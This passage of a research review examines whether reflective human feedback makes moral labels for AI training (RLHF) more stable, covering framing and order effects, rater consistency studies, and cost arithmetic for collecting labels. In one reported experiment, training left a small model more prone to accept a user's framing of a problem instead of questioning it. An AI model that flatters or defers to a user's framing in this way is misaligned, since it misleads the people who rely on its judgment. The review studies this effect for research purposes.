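A model's choices can also stay stable while the probabilities behind them change. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns quick decisions and probabilities instead of text. Jev solved every puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test in all 500 attempts at each. On the classic framing problem, it chose the sure option 100% of the time under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording, but the probability it assigned to the gamble was 34 points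 higher under the loss wording. In an adapted version of the problem, that probability was 11 points lower under the loss wording. Using Jev's probabilities as labels would therefore introduce a large framing effect that is almost absent from its choices.

### Training a model to argue well

Developers can also reward good moral reasoning during training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this with a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the kinds of argument that won.

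The researchers tested the model on other moral questions before and after training. They also gave the untrained model four carefully chosen examples of good answers.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
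| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

The first two measures don't quite match the effects in human studies. The first swaps two options within one question, not two cases, and the second records whether a reply accepts the user's account of a problem instead of questioning it. Still, the results show that a model can become less sensitive to order without becoming less sensitive to framing. The four examples almost eliminated changes due to reordering, while acceptance of the user's framing rose more than fivefold.

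The rise after training is small, and it is based on the model's scores of its own replies. When a larger model rescored the same replies, the rise was 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). The two models' scores for individual replies agreed only weakly, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to take the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's message. More reasoning did not solve the problem. When training also shaped the reasoning that precedes the answer, the model reasoned longer about users' problems than the main trained model did (462 words against 343) and accepted their framing 5.8 points more often. These results come from one small model, with a single run of each kind of training. Reasoning was on throughout,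 so the experiment can't show what would happen without it.

The gain in stability did not carry over to another task either. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked the trained model to pick the better of two arguments written by people, swapping the arguments reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) had found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' moral judgments. A developer might therefore welcome a model that changes its verdict half as often when options swap places, but that model may be less consistent when it rates other people's arguments.

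## Would reflective human feedback give AI training more stable moral labels?

Reflection might make moral labels easier to check, but there is little reason to expect it to make them depend less on wording. Giving different raters different wordings reduces that dependence directly and costs less. Researchers have studied rewording, repeated judgments and written reasons in the feedback used to train AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether reflection reduces a framing effect there. The answer therefore relies on the psychology experiments and some arithmetic.

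### How a judgment becomes a label

Many human judgments enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses from a language model, or score a single one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their answers. The developer then trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on these judgments because they can't write human preferences down precisely enough for a model to optimise them directly. When raters disagree, developers often keep only the majority answer. If the wording of a case swayed that majority, the reward model learns the effect of the wording as though it were a human value.

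### Three meanings of "stable"

A developer who wants more stable labels might mean any of these:

- The rater would give the same answer to another wording of the case.
- The rater would give the same answer on another day.
- Other raters would give the same answer.

Nearly all the experiments on reflection test the effects of wording or case order. They provide little evidence on whether people who reflect give the same answers a week later or agree more with each other.

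A label can be stable in one of these ways but not the others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater may give the same scores every week and still disagree with someone who takes the word to mean "emotionally supportive".

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied people who labelled techniques of social influence and later repeated some of the work. Raters agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 and with each other at about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since raters who are learning a task should revise a few early answers.

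Agreement between raters can also vary with how far apart in time they label the same item. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), agreement about the sentiment of tweets was 0.98 when raters labelled a tweet within the same minute, and about 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. The later batches had the widest gaps, so something else that changed during the project may partly explain the difference. The raters' speed was unrelated to their agreement.

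### A label that flips with the wording

In the first rescue problem in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 83% of academics outside philosophy chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 43% when they were described in terms of lives saved. A developer who used the majority answer as the label would record "risky" for the first wording and "sure" for the second.

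Adding raters does not solve this. Suppose the developer wants to know the average share across the two wordings, 63%, because there is no reason to favour either. An estimate based on one wording will be off by 20 points on average, however many people answer. More raters reduce only the random error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ raters = 0.20² + 0.23 ÷ n

The 0.23 is 0.63 × 0.37, the variance of a single answer at the average share. With six raters, 0.23 ÷ 6 is about 0.04, the same as the squared bias. In larger groups, the choice of wording matters more than chance. (The exact variance differs between the wordings, which puts the crossover at about four raters for "deaths" and six for "lives saved".)

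Adding raters makes a majority label more likely to flip with the framing. If all the raters read about lives saved, the majority will choose the sure option 63% of the time in a panel of five, 76% in a panel of 25, and 92% in a panel of 101.

Giving every rater the same wording can also make a label look more trustworthy than it is. Two raters will agree 72% of the time if both read about deaths, but only 45% of the time if they read different wordings. A developer who judges label quality by agreement would therefore prefer a single wording, even though it hides the framing effect.

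Suppose reflection doubles the time per answer, roughly as it did in that experiment, but doesn't change the framing gap. The same budget then pays for half as many raters, and the label still flips with the wording. If the average stays at 63%, stopping the flip requires more than 50% of raters to choose the risky programme under the "lives saved" wording, which means cutting the gap from 40 points to below 26. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large and did not detect one, so a short delay with a good instruction probably wouldn't be enough.

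The table compares ways to spend a fixed budget by their typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in estimating the 63% average. It assumes a reflective answer costs twice as much as an ordinary one.

| Method | Budget for 20 ordinary answers | Budget for 100 ordinary answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wording, ordinary answers | 22 points | 20 points |
| One wording, reflective answers, gap unchanged | 24 points | 21 points |
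| One wording, reflective answers, gap halved | 18 points | 12 points |
| One wording, reflective answers, gap eliminated | 15 points | 7 points |
| Both wordings, ordinary answers, half the raters on each | 10 points | 4 points |

Collecting answers to both wordings is better than even reflection that works perfectly, because the developer can afford twice as many answers as with reflection. It takes no extra rating time if each rater sees only one version. However, someone must write the second version and check that it describes the same facts, which is harder for a long story about a family quarrel than for a numerical problem about 600 lives. Asking every rater about both versions would double the number of answers, and many people would match their second answer to their first.

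Collecting answers to both wordings reveals the 40-point gap, so the developer can mark the case as unsettled instead of training a model on a firm label. None of this proves that 63% is the right answer. The same approach works for order effects. If each rater sees the cases in a different random order, the influence of earlier cases becomes random error, which more raters do reduce.

### Wording and order effects in real feedback

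Ghafouri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that wording affects the labels used in AI research. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had nearly the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

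Wording may not explain all of these differences. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so there is no measure of how much a person's ratings vary when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so this variation can be large.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. But the filtered labels aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly favor harsh raters. It is still unknown whether filtering improves the resulting models.

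Choosing stable raters in advance also looks difficult. In the same data, demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in people's consistency. This fits the finding that when people see only one wording, reflective people are about as swayed by it as everyone else.

Order and layout affect labels too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier study in which raters found offensive language in 40% of tweets when that question and one about hate speech were on the same screen, and in 34% in a version that changed the order of the questions. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and scoring the next ones as less subjective. Neither project tested whether slower or more careful raters would have shown smaller effects.

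### The same choice on another day

Studies of kidney allocation show how often people change a moral choice when nothing relevant has changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of its two studies analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. It repeated six comparisons, with the patients and their characteristics rearranged on the screen.

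People departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested comparisons, and 1% of the time or less on the three easy ones. A pop-up window asked them to confirm every choice, but they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. So an immediate chance to reconsider caught few of the answers that would differ in another session.

People also took longer to give unstable answers. On one contested comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that spending too little time caused the instability.

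In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Slower answers were again slightly less stable.

These correlations mean that a developer can't treat slow answers as the reliable ones. They don't show that taking longer makes answers unstable, because neither study assigned anyone to think for longer, and a close call probably makes people both slow and inconsistent. The studies also give a rough baseline for research on wording, since a contested answer may change 10% or 20% of the time with no rewording.

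Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Some of those shifts may have been real changes of mind. If so, a developer has to decide whether the model should follow the earlier view or the later one, and can't settle that by collecting more data on the choices alone.

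### Judging again after seeing what others think

Another way to get people to reconsider is to show them how a group judged the same case. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested this with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. For each of two dilemmas, participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were, then saw some information about the forum users' verdicts and judged the dilemma again. The control group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead of seeing that information.

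| What people saw before judging again | Share of verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| No information about the group | 3.2% |
| How certain each side was | 6.6% |
| How the group had split | 8.9% |
| Both | 5.2% |

Some people saw how the group had split but no arguments, so they could respond only to the numbers. Those who learned they were in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Chen and colleagues point out that their results can't show whether the revised judgments were any better.

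The experiment did not test framing, because the wording of each dilemma stayed the same. But it suggests that this kind of feedback could increase agreement between raters without making their labels depend less on wording. Suppose everyone in the earlier group had read the rescue problem worded in terms of deaths. New raters would learn that 83% of people chose the risky programme, and that wording would then influence even the raters who had read the version about lives saved.

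The control group's 3.2% is also lower than the rates in the kidney studies. The cases differ, but people who judge again within minutes can remember their first answer, so an immediate repeat is a poor test of whether they would give the same label a week later.

### Reasons that other people can check

The best argument for reflective labels is that a reviewer can question a rater's written reasons, which isn't possible when the rater only ticks a box. For example, a rater who writes "200 people are certain to live" may have considered only part of the outcome, and the reviewer can ask about the other 400 who would die.

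Reasons might also help to separate a change of mind from a lapse of attention, which Keswani and colleagues found hard to do from choices alone. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about the relevance of some fact about a patient while reasoning about it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether a patient's dependants should count. These changes of mind would look like noise in a dataset of choices.

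Developers have begun to collect people's reasons and criteria along with their rankings. In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI asked people to rank four responses to each prompt, explain their choices and write their own criteria for a good response. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that members of the public wrote for particular prompts, to show which values underlie their disagreements. Criteria such as "state both how many live and how many die" could make a model's answers less one-sided, but that benefit would come from the content of the criteria. These projects did not test whether people who wrote reasons were less affected by wording.

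People can also give the same reason but reach different verdicts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of AI responses before choosing one and picking a reason from a short list. The link between giving the same reason and making the same choice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). People who agreed with each other reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two responses. Both habits take extra time, so the time spent on a label is a poor guide to its quality.

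### Judgments that people stand by

Considered judgments may also be the ones people want a model to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for the degree to which people still support an outcome when they look back on it. On this view, satisfying a momentary preference can lead to regret, while something that feels like a sacrifice at first can earn approval later. The result depends on when someone asks, though, because people's preferences keep changing.

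This is a reasonable ground for preferring reflective labels even if they are no more stable, but it is separate from whether they resist framing. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, many people who saw both wordings of a disease problem thought it was fairly reasonable to answer them differently, so a person might endorse two conflicting judgments.

Some projects build reflection into how they collect feedback. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide each person through a dialogue about what they value. It cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences when prompted to think about trade-offs, though that research did not test moral framing. In Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 people sampled to represent the US population considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who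 wants advice about abortion. The project aimed to find the moral intuitions that participants considered wisest and organise them into a "moral graph" for training models.

This kind of deliberation may need to be repeated. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, many of the teams OpenAI funded to gather public views found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day.

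### Who deliberates, and what deliberation changes

Prompting people to reflect can change their verdicts. If asking for reasons makes people give more weight to moral rules, a model trained on labels given with reasons will learn a somewhat different morality from one trained on quick labels. That may be an improvement, but developers should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of trying to reduce noise.

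Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) note in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* that people change their behaviour when they know they are training AI. More time to think may give raters more opportunity to choose answers for their effect on the model.

People also drop out of demanding tasks or skip the optional parts. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where written explanations were optional, people provided them for 64% of their judgments. These figures don't show that the people who made the effort had different moral views, but even a moderate difference could reverse a label. If 60% of the most willing third would call an act wrong and 40% of everyone else would, then 53% of the whole group would not call it wrong,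 but a developer who heard only from the willing third would label it wrong.

Forced delays would also lose some useful information. People often answer faster when they have a strong preference, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes using response times to learn from raters whose preferences differ. A compulsory 15-second wait would hide the difference between a rater who was sure after 5 seconds and one who needed 12.

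A developer can get most of the benefit of written reasons without paying for them on every label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full consistency checks are expensive and suggest running them on small subsets of the data. Reasons could be collected the same way. All raters would answer at a normal pace, with different raters seeing different wordings, and a random sample of them would also have to explain their answers. Paying that sample for the extra time should reduce dropout, and comparing their verdicts with everyone else's would show whether asking for reasons had changed the verdicts.
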